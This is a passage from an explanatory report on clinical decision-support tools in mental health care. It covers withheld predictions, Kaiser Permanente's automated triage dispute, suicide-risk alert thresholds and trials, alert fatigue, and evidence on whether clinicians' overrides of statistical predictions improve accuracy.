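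The participants read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether each patient needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Every participant first worked through three cases alone, then six more with a tool that scored each condition separately. Three of those six included a prediction that was usually wrong.

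The researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see all the predictions. For the other 134, they replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the tool was usually wrong.

| Outcome | No tool | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
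| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. The researchers compared both groups with unaided work but not with each other, so the 5-point gain could be due to chance. The gain came entirely from fewer unnecessary treatments. Clinicians missed as many necessary treatments when the tool withheld a prediction as when it showed a wrong one, and significantly more than when they worked alone.

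Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and deliberately hid a few correct ones. A real tool would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would show more wrong predictions. Participants also did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones, though it would not easily explain why only missed treatments rose. The nearest equivalent in psychiatry might be a tool that reports separately on depression, psychosis and substance use, and withholds its result for psychosis. A clinician might then treat the depression and overlook the psychosis.

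### Why silence can reassure

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a score to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm before continuing that it did not mean this. Or the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the one without a score.

A clinician who has used a tool for months also has good reason to worry a little less about patients without an ordinary risk flag. In the clinic described earlier, 20 of 1,000 patients will attempt suicide, and the tool flags ten of them along with 49 others. Ten of the 941 unflagged patients will make an attempt, or about 1%, which is half the clinic's base rate.

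Reading a missing flag as a sign of low risk becomes dangerous when the flag is missing for another reason. The tool may have abstained, the patient may be outside its scope, or the software may have failed to run. Each of these can leave the same blank space on the screen as a low-risk result, though none is evidence of low risk.

A label saying why the space is blank may not be enough, since participants in the experiment saw one and still missed more treatments. Familiarity with such tools might help. Among the 181 participants who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher when the tool withheld its predictions than when there was no tool, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had used one. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group was older and included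 more physicians.

A service could go further and keep the patient in the urgent queue until a clinician has recorded a judgement on whatever the tool withheld. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a requirement.

### The triage dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente and its therapists in Northern California disagree about whether software is already making a decision that belongs to a clinician. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker, handled triage there from 2019 until Kaiser reassigned her in May 2025. She told NPR that licensed clinicians used to spend 10 to 15 minutes screening each patient, but that now unlicensed operators do it from a script or the patient completes an online "e-visit". A colleague in Walnut Creek said the triage team there had shrunk from nine people to three.

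About 2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals went on strike for a day in March 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026), Kaiser denied the union's claim that it was replacing therapists with AI and said that AI would not replace human assessment.

The National Union of Healthcare Workers later filed a complaint with regulators about the e-visit. According to the union's account in CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), patients who think they may have anxiety or depression answer multiple-choice questions, and the tool immediately recommends care, which may be virtual therapy, a class or a self-care app. Union members say they have seen no evidence that a licensed mental health clinician reads the answers first. Marcucci-Morris pointed out that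 people with depression often play down their symptoms.

Kaiser told CalMatters that no AI in the tool diagnoses patients, makes clinical decisions or judges whether care is medically necessary. It said that the e-visit was an additional path to care and that patients could phone a live person instead. *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also reports Kaiser's statement that therapists and union representatives helped develop the tool. The union's president told Becker's that the practice broke state law whether or not the technology counted as AI.

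Much of what Kaiser and the union say could be true at once. A questionnaire with fixed rules might involve no AI and make no diagnosis, yet still determine whether a patient is offered a therapist or an app. Kaiser's denial is mainly about whether the tool uses AI or diagnoses patients, while the union objects to how it affects the care they are offered. They also disagree about timing. In a 2025 blog post, Kaiser said a health care professional reviews patients' answers and a reply arrives within four hours. The union says recommendations appear almost at once. If the review comes after the recommendation, a patient might already have accepted the app by the time anyone reads the answers.

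The limit on patients may also not hold, because people choose the anxiety or depression questionnaire themselves. A person with bipolar disorder could plausibly start with the depression form. Tianna Luy, a Kaiser therapist quoted in KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI* (2026), said that questionnaires can't really show whether someone is manic or at risk of harming themselves.

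Neither side has published evidence that shows whether patients are worse off. In *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, the journalist Nick Romeo (2026) reports workers' accounts of dangerous delays and missed diagnoses, but those accounts can't show whether such problems have become more common. Kaiser says that members wait an average of six days for a non-urgent appointment and get urgent ones within 48 hours. Those figures measure speed, and a patient whom the tool wrongly classed as non-urgent could still be seen within six days. It would be more useful to know how many patients needed urgent care soon after the e-visit directed them to an app or a class.

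California's Department of Managed Health Care said in July that it was investigating the complaint. In early September, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health services (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). According to KALW, the resolution opposed contract proposals that would let Kaiser exclude therapists from clinical decisions and refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. The two sides had not agreed on a contract or a date for their next negotiation. A limited search found no statement from Kaiser about Limbic's software after the one it gave NPR in April, during its evaluation.

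## When should a case be stopped for a clinician's judgement?

An override trigger can stop a case even when the patient is within the tool's scope and the tool has produced an answer. In suicide prevention, the trigger is usually a risk score above a threshold. A score misses people whose records don't show their risk, so services need other triggers too. In a randomised trial in neurology clinics, clinicians chose to assess flagged patients about ten times as often when an alert interrupted them as when only an icon appeared in the record. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts.

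### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk above a threshold | The estimated risk of a suicide attempt is 2% or more | Patients whose records resemble those of people who later made an attempt | Anyone below the threshold who makes an attempt |
| Low confidence | The estimate falls near the line between urgent and routine | Borderline cases | Errors the tool makes with high confidence |
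| Missing or unusual data | The patient has made only one previous visit | Scores based on too little information | Facts that nobody recorded in a record that looks complete |
| Conflict with the patient's account | A flag appears, but the patient denies suicidal thoughts | Concealed risk, and flags based on old information | Cases where the record and the patient are wrong in the same way |
| Irreversible or coercive action | Someone proposes to admit a patient against their will | Serious errors, whatever the score | Harm from doing nothing, such as a long wait |

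Most of these triggers would miss Marta's heart disease. The tool could rank venlafaxine first with high confidence because it can't read the letter from her cardiologist, so a low-confidence trigger would not stop the case. Dr Osei can change an antidepressant later, so a trigger for irreversible actions would not stop it either. A missing-data trigger might stop it if it applied to every patient with a scanned document that the software had not read.

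Sparse records are a common form of missing data. Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, point out that a model has almost no data on a patient who is new to a health system. A low score may then reflect only an empty record. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, found that their model's overall accuracy barely changed with the minimum record length they required. But half of their patients had records going back nine years or more, so this result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy for someone on a first visit.

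Unusual data can be harder to detect when a whole population differs from the one the developers used. Walsh and colleagues built their model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* compared it with a model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems. To find half of the patients who attempted suicide within 90 days, clinicians would have had to assess 177 people per attempt with the Vanderbilt model and 61 with the Network's model. Each patient's record could have looked ordinary, so a service would notice the problem only by testing the model on its own patients as a group.

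### Where to set the risk threshold

A threshold depends on what an assessment can achieve and what it costs. Let p be the probability that a patient needs an assessment, B the net benefit of assessing a patient who needs it, and C the cost of assessing one who does not. The expected benefit of an assessment is pB, and its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Assessing is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

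p > C/(B + C).

Suppose C is the time and distress of a 20-minute assessment that the patient did not need, and a service judges B, the benefit of assessing a patient who does need it, to be 49 times as large. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. Among 100 patients with a 3% risk, three need the assessment and 97 don't, so assessing them all brings a benefit of 147C and a burden of 97C. For 100 patients with a 1% risk, the benefit is 49C and the burden 99C, so the service would do better to use the time elsewhere.

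B is much smaller than the value of preventing a suicide attempt, because many assessments don't lead to help that would prevent one. If the service lost most of its follow-up care and B fell to 4.9C, the threshold would rise to 17%. The rule also treats C as fixed. If the threshold produces 60 flags a week and staff have time for only 40 assessments, the other 20 displace other care, so C is higher for them.

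The probability also has to be for the right event. In Walsh and colleagues' 2021 study, patients in settings without universal screening whose predicted risk was above 3.2% had suicidal thoughts recorded within 30 days after 4.3% of visits and an attempt after 0.4%. A service that thinks everyone with suicidal thoughts needs an assessment should use a p about ten times as high as a service that counts only attempts.

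Vanderbilt's researchers instead chose their 2% threshold because it marked the start of the highest-risk group in their validation data. This shows where risk was concentrated but doesn't account for the benefits and drawbacks of acting on it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that the right threshold depends on the clinical context, and they prefer probabilities to labels such as "high risk". With a probability, a service can apply different thresholds to different actions.

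For involuntary admission, C includes the patient's loss of liberty and perhaps of trust in services. If C were half of B, the threshold would be 33%. In the suicide-risk studies in this section, at most about 5% of flagged patients went on to make an attempt. That is far below the threshold, so a flag could justify asking questions but not detaining the patient. A service therefore needs a separate trigger for coercive actions.

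Some critics would abandon risk thresholds. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* sets out their two main objections: false positives expose patients to intrusion or coercion, and patients below the threshold may go without treatment because their score reassures clinicians. It notes that clinical guidelines instead recommend a full assessment for every psychiatric inpatient and psychiatric emergency patient. That is reasonable on a psychiatric ward, but a neurology clinic with thousands of visits can't assess everyone this way, so it must either choose which patients to ask about suicide or rely on each clinician to remember to ask.

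### A trial of alerts in neurology clinics

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of showing the Vanderbilt flag. The trial ran for six months from August 2022 in neurology clinics for movement, neuromuscular and cognitive disorders. The researchers chose neurology because conditions such as Huntington's disease raise the risk of suicide and because not all of the clinics screened every patient.

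When a patient checked in, the model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Of 7,732 encounters, 596 (8%) had an estimated risk of at least 2%. These involved 561 patients, with an average age of 59, and 71 clinicians. The software randomly assigned each encounter to one of two displays. In one, an alert window opened over the clinician's work. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a summary panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to see the same window.

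Clinicians could choose from the window to screen the patient with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, or to assess them in another way. This choice was the trial's main outcome. The researchers also searched the clinical notes for documented assessments, both in the trial and in encounters from a year earlier with similar predicted risks.

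| | Interruptive alert | Passive icon | Same clinics, year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Assessment documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinicians, the odds of choosing to screen were 17.7 times as high with the interruptive alert (95% CI 6.4 to 48.8). The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large effect. The software assigned the displays at random, so the interruption probably caused the difference.

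The effect on documented assessments was smaller. In 58 of the 121 encounters where clinicians chose to screen after an interruption, the notes contained no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the patient but written nothing down, and others may have clicked the option just to close the window. With the passive icon, 11 of the 12 decisions to screen led to a documented assessment, perhaps because clinicians who opened it already intended to assess the patient.

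The comparison with the year before is weaker evidence. The researchers had promoted the trial through seminars, emails and a video, which could have prompted some assessments on their own. Documented assessments were also rarer with the passive icon than in the year before, which is odd because an icon seems unlikely to discourage assessment. The published counts for the trial may include only encounters in which a clinician first chose to screen through the flag, while the earlier count includes any assessment in the notes. If so, the comparison understates assessments in both trial groups relative to the previous year.

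### Why the trial recorded no suicide attempts

The average predicted risk was 3.4% in the interruptive group and 3.3% in the passive group. If those figures were accurate, about 20 of the 596 encounters would have been followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days, but the researchers recorded none. They also found no suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or mental health emergency visits during follow-up.

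With 20 attempts expected, the chance of seeing none is about one in 500 million. The assessments can't explain the gap either, because clinicians chose to screen in only 133 encounters, and at the predicted rates about 15 attempts would still have followed the other 463.

Incomplete follow-up could partly explain why the researchers found no attempts. VUMC (2025), the medical centre's news service, describes the follow-up as a review of the centre's own health records, so the researchers could have missed attempts that were treated at other hospitals or not treated at all. But even if the records captured only one attempt in four, five recorded attempts would have been expected, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%.

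The most likely explanation is that the model was poorly calibrated and its percentages were too high. In the 2021 validation, the model made 6,517 predictions between 2% and 24% in settings without universal screening, and attempts followed 29 of them (0.445%). At that rate, about 2.7 attempts would be expected in the trial, and the chance of recording none would be about 7%, which is somewhat unlikely but not surprising. The validation also relied on Vanderbilt's records, so its rate already leaves out some attempts that the records missed.

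The absence of suicidal thoughts is harder to explain. If they had been recorded only a quarter as often as in the 2021 study's highest-risk group, about six cases would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 600. Neurology outpatients may have been at much lower risk than the hospital, emergency and day-surgery patients in the validation, or their doctors may seldom record suicidal thoughts. The 2021 study concluded that developers must recalibrate such models before using them in new settings.

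A badly calibrated model can still rank the highest-risk patients first, but the predicted risk at its threshold doesn't match the true risk. At a true risk of 0.445%, an assessment is worthwhile only if B is at least 224 times C, compared with 49 times at 2%. A brief conversation might still meet that condition, especially if it also reveals suicidal thoughts that would not have led to an attempt.

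Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to detect a change in suicide attempts. By a standard sample-size calculation, showing that alerts halved a rate of 0.445% would take about 10,500 flagged encounters in each group. These clinics would need nearly 18 years to produce that many.

### When dismissing a flag is reasonable

Clinicians did not choose to screen in 168 of the 289 encounters with an interruptive alert. Each of these counts as an override, but the trial doesn't show how many were mistakes. The researchers had expected clinicians to disagree with some alerts for good reason. They obtained permission to run the trial without patients' consent partly because asking for consent would have raised the subject of suicide in encounters where a clinician might sensibly have decided not to raise it.

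The threshold rule helps to explain why. Suppose a neurologist, Dr Shah, sees a flag that puts Mr Lowe's risk at 3%. Mr Lowe's psychiatrist assessed him the day before and agreed a safety plan with him. His risk is still 3%, but repeating the assessment would add little. If B falls from 49C to 9C, the threshold for another assessment rises to 10%, and Dr Shah can reasonably dismiss the flag. If the psychiatrist's note were a year old, dismissing it would be much harder to defend.

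Because suicide attempts are so rare, the patient's outcome is a poor test of the clinician's decision. A reviewer has to ask what the clinician knew at the time and whether it was relevant to the patient's risk or to the value of another assessment.

The trial collected little of this information. Clinicians left comments on 40 of the 596 encounters, and 32 of these comments were about whether they had screened the patient or whether the result was negative. In four, clinicians wrote that the alert was inappropriate for the patient, and in two, that they had put off the screening. With the passive icon, no one can tell how many clinicians decided against an assessment and how many never noticed the words on the screen.

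### When the patient denies what the flag suggests

Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, describe a workflow with a conflict trigger. Their trial covers mental health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners, and will compare rates of suicide attempts before and after the change.

In these clinics, a visit typically begins with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose ninth question asks how often the patient has thought about self-harm or being better off dead. Suppose a patient, Mr Doyle, answers "not at all". In usual care, the process can end there, although a clinician who is still worried may continue. It can also end if he refuses the questionnaire or staff forget to give it to him.

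Under the new workflow, the clinician also sees whether the model has flagged Doyle. If it has, the clinician is expected to go on to a full assessment, the C-SSRS, as if Doyle had answered yes. A yes from Doyle still leads to the assessment if the model hasn't flagged him. The clinician then decides on treatment from the assessment, without using the model, partly because patients and clinicians had worried that risk models could lead to coercive or inappropriate care.

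Stumbo and colleagues expect the flag to help with people who miss or refuse the questionnaire, don't believe they are at risk, or hide that they are. The last group is the hardest to help, because the C-SSRS also depends on what the patient says. If Doyle denies everything a second time, the workflow may end. The trigger gives the clinician a reason to ask more carefully, and perhaps to discuss why his record caused concern, but he can still refuse to answer.

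Goklish and colleagues estimated how much a conflict trigger could detect. They analysed 26,896 emergency visits by adults who had answered a short suicide questionnaire at an Indian Health Service facility in the US southwest. A suicide attempt or death followed 102 of the visits within 90 days. The researchers then worked out which visits different rules would have flagged.

| Rule | Share of the 102 visits found | Flagged visits followed by an attempt or death |
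|---|---|---|
| Positive questionnaire | 18% | 2.2% |
| Model score in the top 5% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Either of these | 48% | 2.7% |
| Both of these | 13% | 5.0% |
| Positive questionnaire or model score in the top 25% | 80% | 1.2% |

Requiring both a positive questionnaire and a high model score gives the fewest false alarms, but it would mean ignoring patients who disclose suicidal thoughts when their score is low. Goklish and colleagues instead suggest using the model to prompt a second look after a negative questionnaire, or when staff have missed the questionnaire. Staff documented no screening in 37% of all emergency visits.

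The extra work can be estimated from their figures. Adding the model's top 5% to the questionnaire would flag about 1,000 more visits and find about 31 more of the 102, or one for every 32 reassessments. Extending the rule to the top 25% would flag another 5,200 visits and find about 32 more, or one for every 160. A clinic might accept the first rule but not the second. Identifying these patients would not necessarily have prevented an attempt.

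The trigger would probably add less where patients' answers are more informative. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, studied 120,398 encounters at Vanderbilt, where nurses typically asked the C-SSRS questions in person. Answers showing any sign of risk identified 69% of attempts within 30 days, while the top tenth of model scores identified 29%. When the two were combined, the top tenth of scores identified 78% to 80%. In the emergency department that Goklish and colleagues studied, the questionnaire identified far fewer of the attempts, and nobody had validated it for American Indian patients. A service should find out how well its questions work before deciding how many negative answers to recheck.

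### Alert fatigue and the evidence from prescribing

Every trigger adds to the alerts clinicians already receive. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* describes alert fatigue as a mental state in which too many alerts use up time and energy, so clinicians ignore important ones along with the rest. Walsh and colleagues did not measure alert fatigue, and VUMC reports that they want future studies to measure it.

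The 71 clinicians in their trial received 289 interruptive alerts, an average of about four each in six months. In Bentley and colleagues' Boston focus groups, 14 of the 40 participants said they already received more than 20 automated alerts a week from all sources. A 42% response rate to an unfamiliar alert that appears about every six weeks may not last if the alert appears every day.

When alerts are common, as in prescribing software, clinicians may override most of them. A limited search found no override rate for psychiatric prescribing alone, so the figures here come from general medicine. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 opioid allergy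 alerts at two Boston hospitals over a decade and found that the override rate rose to 89.7% in 2013. Alert fatigue would produce such a rise, but many of the recorded allergies were reactions such as stomach upset that did not involve the immune system, so prescribers may have had good reason to proceed.

Many overrides are sound decisions, even when override rates are high. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in US primary care, of which prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate ones, 34 put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction that can occur when a patient takes an antidepressant with certain other drugs. A psychiatrist who dismisses interaction alerts out of habit could make the same mistake.

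Better data would remove some of the false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Some alerts were false because the software did not account for the patient's QTc, a measurement of heart rhythm that several psychiatric drugs can lengthen. An alert that appeared only when the QTc was long or missing would interrupt prescribers less often and give them more reason to stop.

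### Recording an override and routing it to someone else

A recorded reason is useful only if someone can act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Doctors who gave these reasons were accepting the warning, so the override rate exaggerates how often doctors disagreed with the alerts. The rate also doesn't show whether they did the monitoring or changed the dose.

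A suicide-risk alert could offer clinicians a few reasons for overriding it, each with its own next step. If a psychiatrist chooses "assessed in the past week", the software can search for their note and close the alert if it finds one. If they choose "no time today", the case can go to a named nurse who phones the patient before the end of the next day. "Not appropriate for this patient" needs a short explanation, because the software can't check it. Reviewers could read a sample of those explanations each month to find poor decisions and groups of patients for whom the alert is useless.

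Sending every override to a second clinician would take a lot of time and change few decisions. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations, or about one changed prescription for every 40 reviews. The effort may be worthwhile for very severe interactions. For suicide-risk flags, a service could reserve second opinions for patients with several warning signs and for any proposal to use coercion. The second clinician should record a view before reading the first one's reasons, or they may simply defer to the first clinician.

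Services can also make it easier to increase a patient's care than to reduce it. A receptionist worried by a phone call might be able to move a referral into the urgent queue with one click, while moving it out would require a clinician to read the letter and give a reason. This reflects the threshold rule, since an unnecessary early appointment usually does much less harm than a missed emergency.

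The risk is that the urgent queue fills up. In the invented referral service described earlier, 40 of the 400 monthly referrals are urgent. If staff move one in ten of the others into the urgent queue to be safe, it grows from 40 to 76, and patients in real danger wait longer. Clinicians therefore need time set aside to move people back down. By contrast, starting an involuntary admission should require an in-person examination and a second opinion, and a single clinician should be able to stop it.

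## Do clinicians' overrides improve on the tool?

In studies that checked predictions against later events, professionals' overrides usually made the predictions less accurate. Most of this evidence comes from criminal justice, where assessors can raise or lower a person's calculated risk of reoffending. Randomised trials in psychotherapy have tested tools that clinicians could overrule, but have not tested the overrides themselves. The case for overriding is strongest when the clinician has decisive information that the tool lacks.

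### Meehl's broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them in a fixed way. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the statistical method did at least as well in all of them.

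Some psychologists objected that statistics describe groups, but clinicians deal with individuals. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reply that a patient considering an operation would still want to know how often it works and how many people die from it.

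Meehl's own example is a better argument for overrides. A formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to keep relying on the 84%.

Researchers leave such facts out of formulas because each one is rare. But there may be many of them, and Grove and Meehl accept that together they could affect a sizable group of patients. Marta's heart disease, which the tool missed, is the same kind of fact as the broken leg.

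But the hip cast is an unusually clear case, because anyone can see it and everyone knows that it keeps a person at home. A psychologist who expects a patient to cope because of his "inner strength" cannot be sure that the patient has it or that it will protect him.

### What the old comparisons imply about overrides

Grove and Meehl report a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians at predicting health or human behaviour. They counted one as better only if its lead was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas were better in 64 studies, clinicians were better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, so they gave no basis for leaving a particular type of prediction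 to clinicians.

A 1941 study by Wittman compared a scale with psychiatric staff at predicting the outcome of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. The scale combined 30 items from each patient's history and psychiatric examination, many of them clinical impressions. Across 343 patients, it predicted the outcome correctly in about 81% of cases, compared with about 45% for the staff (both figures calculated from the published breakdown). The staff's impressions were evidently useful, but the scale combined them better than the staff did.

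Grove and Meehl use clinicians' overall record against formulas to argue that most overrides are wrong. Suppose a prediction has only two possible answers. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and they rarely do. Clinicians may not realise this, because they remember the times they could have prevented a formula's mistake and overlook the mistakes they would have added.

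The arithmetic is sound, but the argument proves less than Grove and Meehl claim. In the 64 studies where accuracy was about equal, each side must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements. Many disagreements were not deliberate overrides. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that a clinician can also differ from a formula by weighing the same facts badly or inconsistently.

A smaller number of good overrides could go unnoticed among those ordinary disagreements. Suppose a clinician disagrees with a formula 100 times. In 20 cases she has spotted a broken leg, and she is right in 16. In the other 80 she has weighed the facts differently, and she is right in 30. She is right in only 46 of the 100, so the formula looks better. But giving up her broken-leg overrides would lose 16 right answers to avoid four wrong ones. Grove and Meehl called this a very important question and knew of no study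 that had addressed it.

### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Let *a* be the share of a tool's outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that clinicians correct, and *w* the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. The share of right decisions after review is

a + (1 − a)c − aw.

Review therefore improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)c > aw.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.90), and clinicians correct 40% of its wrong recommendations (*c* = 0.40) but wrongly override 5% of its right ones (*w* = 0.05). Of 1,000 recommendations, clinicians correct 40 of the 100 wrong ones and wrongly override 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.895.

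Review by these clinicians does not raise the tool's accuracy, even though they are eight times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. The tool produces nine right outputs for every wrong one, so they would have to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output for review to raise accuracy. The table shows how review by the same clinicians would affect the accuracy of tools of different quality.

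| Tool's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Right outputs spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

The clinicians improve any tool that is right less than about 89% of the time and worsen any that is right more often. This may be why doctors in the sepsis trial described earlier did so much better than the trial's inaccurate model. In practice, *c* and *w* would change with the tool. Clinicians might override a good tool less often, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

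The number of overrides does not show whether they help. If every override of a wrong recommendation led to the right choice, Dr Amin's ten overrides would raise the tool's accuracy from 90% to 96%, while Dr Berg's ten would lower it to 82%. The value of *w* is not necessarily small, since prescribers in the antidepressant experiment made little use of correct advice.

### When the errors do unequal harm

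Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Let L be the harm that each correction prevents and K the harm that each spoiled output causes. Review reduces total harm if

(1 − a)cL > awK.

In the example with 40 corrections and 45 spoiled outputs, review prevents more harm than it causes if L is more than 1.125 times K. Suppose the tool sorts referrals, and leaving an urgent patient on the slow list does ten times as much harm as seeing a routine patient early. If clinicians only move people up, they take 40 urgent patients off the slow list and see 45 routine patients early. They prevent 400 units of harm and cause 45, so review is clearly worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy.

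If clinicians only move patients down to the slow list, the result reverses. They correctly move 40 routine patients and wrongly move 45 urgent ones, which prevents 40 units of harm and causes 450. Accuracy is 0.895 in both cases, so a service needs to know whether its clinicians' overrides move patients up or down, as well as how many are right.

### Overrides of reoffending scores

Researchers can test overrides more directly in criminal justice. An assessor scores a person on a fixed list of items, and the instrument converts the total into a risk level, which the assessor may then raise or lower. Researchers can later check who reoffended and compare how well the original and adjusted levels predicted it for the same people.

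*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* compared the original risk levels from an Ontario instrument with the levels after assessors' overrides. Assessors overrode the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

Other studies report similar findings. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined adjustments to a closely related instrument, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent and colleagues, 2022) cites that study as evidence that overrides reduce an instrument's predictive value. The later paper concerns the version for young people, which assessors may override only in exceptional cases.

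*Utilization and Implications of the Static-99 in Practice* (2012) studied an instrument used to predict reoffending by people convicted of sexual offences. Clinicians' scores predicted reoffending about as well as researchers' scores, so the clinicians could use the instrument properly. When clinicians adjusted its ratings, their predictions became less accurate, but they did this in only 30 cases, which is too few to support a firm conclusion alone.

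Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, also examined LS/CMI overrides. A blog post by the assessment company MHS, *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, lists their study among several showing that most overrides raise the risk level. It also cites research by Schmidt and colleagues that found override rates as high as 74% for people convicted of sexual offences and 41% for others. Broken-leg cases are supposed to be rare exceptions, so they can't account for override rates this high.

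### Why the adjustments go wrong

*Betting Against the Odds*, another study of the LS/CMI, points out that an assessor might override the result because of a single item already in the score, which counts the same fact twice. If a man has broken his probation conditions three times, for example, the instrument has already added points for this, but the assessor may find it so striking that she also raises his risk level. *Betting Against the Odds* also cites an analysis in which more than half of the items did not significantly distinguish people who reoffended from those who did not. An assessor who gives extra weight to one of those items is probably making the prediction worse.

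Fear of blame may explain why assessors nearly always raised the risk level when they overrode the tool, since a raised level is easier to defend afterwards than a lowered one. An assessor who raises a level for this reason may not think the person is more likely to reoffend, which would help explain why the overrides don't improve prediction.

One study, *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, found professional judgement more accurate than a score. It tested the ERASOR, in which an assessor rates a list of risk factors and then gives an overall clinical rating. The overall rating had a 0.83 chance of ranking a randomly chosen young person who reoffended sexually above one who did not, compared with 0.74 for the total score. Guessing would give 0.5. The difference between the rating and the score was statistically significant.

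The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.96 for the overall rating. The rating was also a planned step in every assessment rather than an occasional decision to overrule a result. Still, the findings suggest that a structured judgement by someone who has just considered each risk factor can add information beyond a total score.

### How far reoffending resembles a clinical outcome

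Reoffending is much more common than suicide. In Wormith and colleagues' *The Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory* (Criminal Justice and Behavior), 44.1% of the people convicted of sexual offences reoffended in some way. Probation officers therefore get far more feedback on their predictions than psychiatrists do. If their overrides still make predictions worse, there is little reason to expect psychiatrists' overrides to do better.

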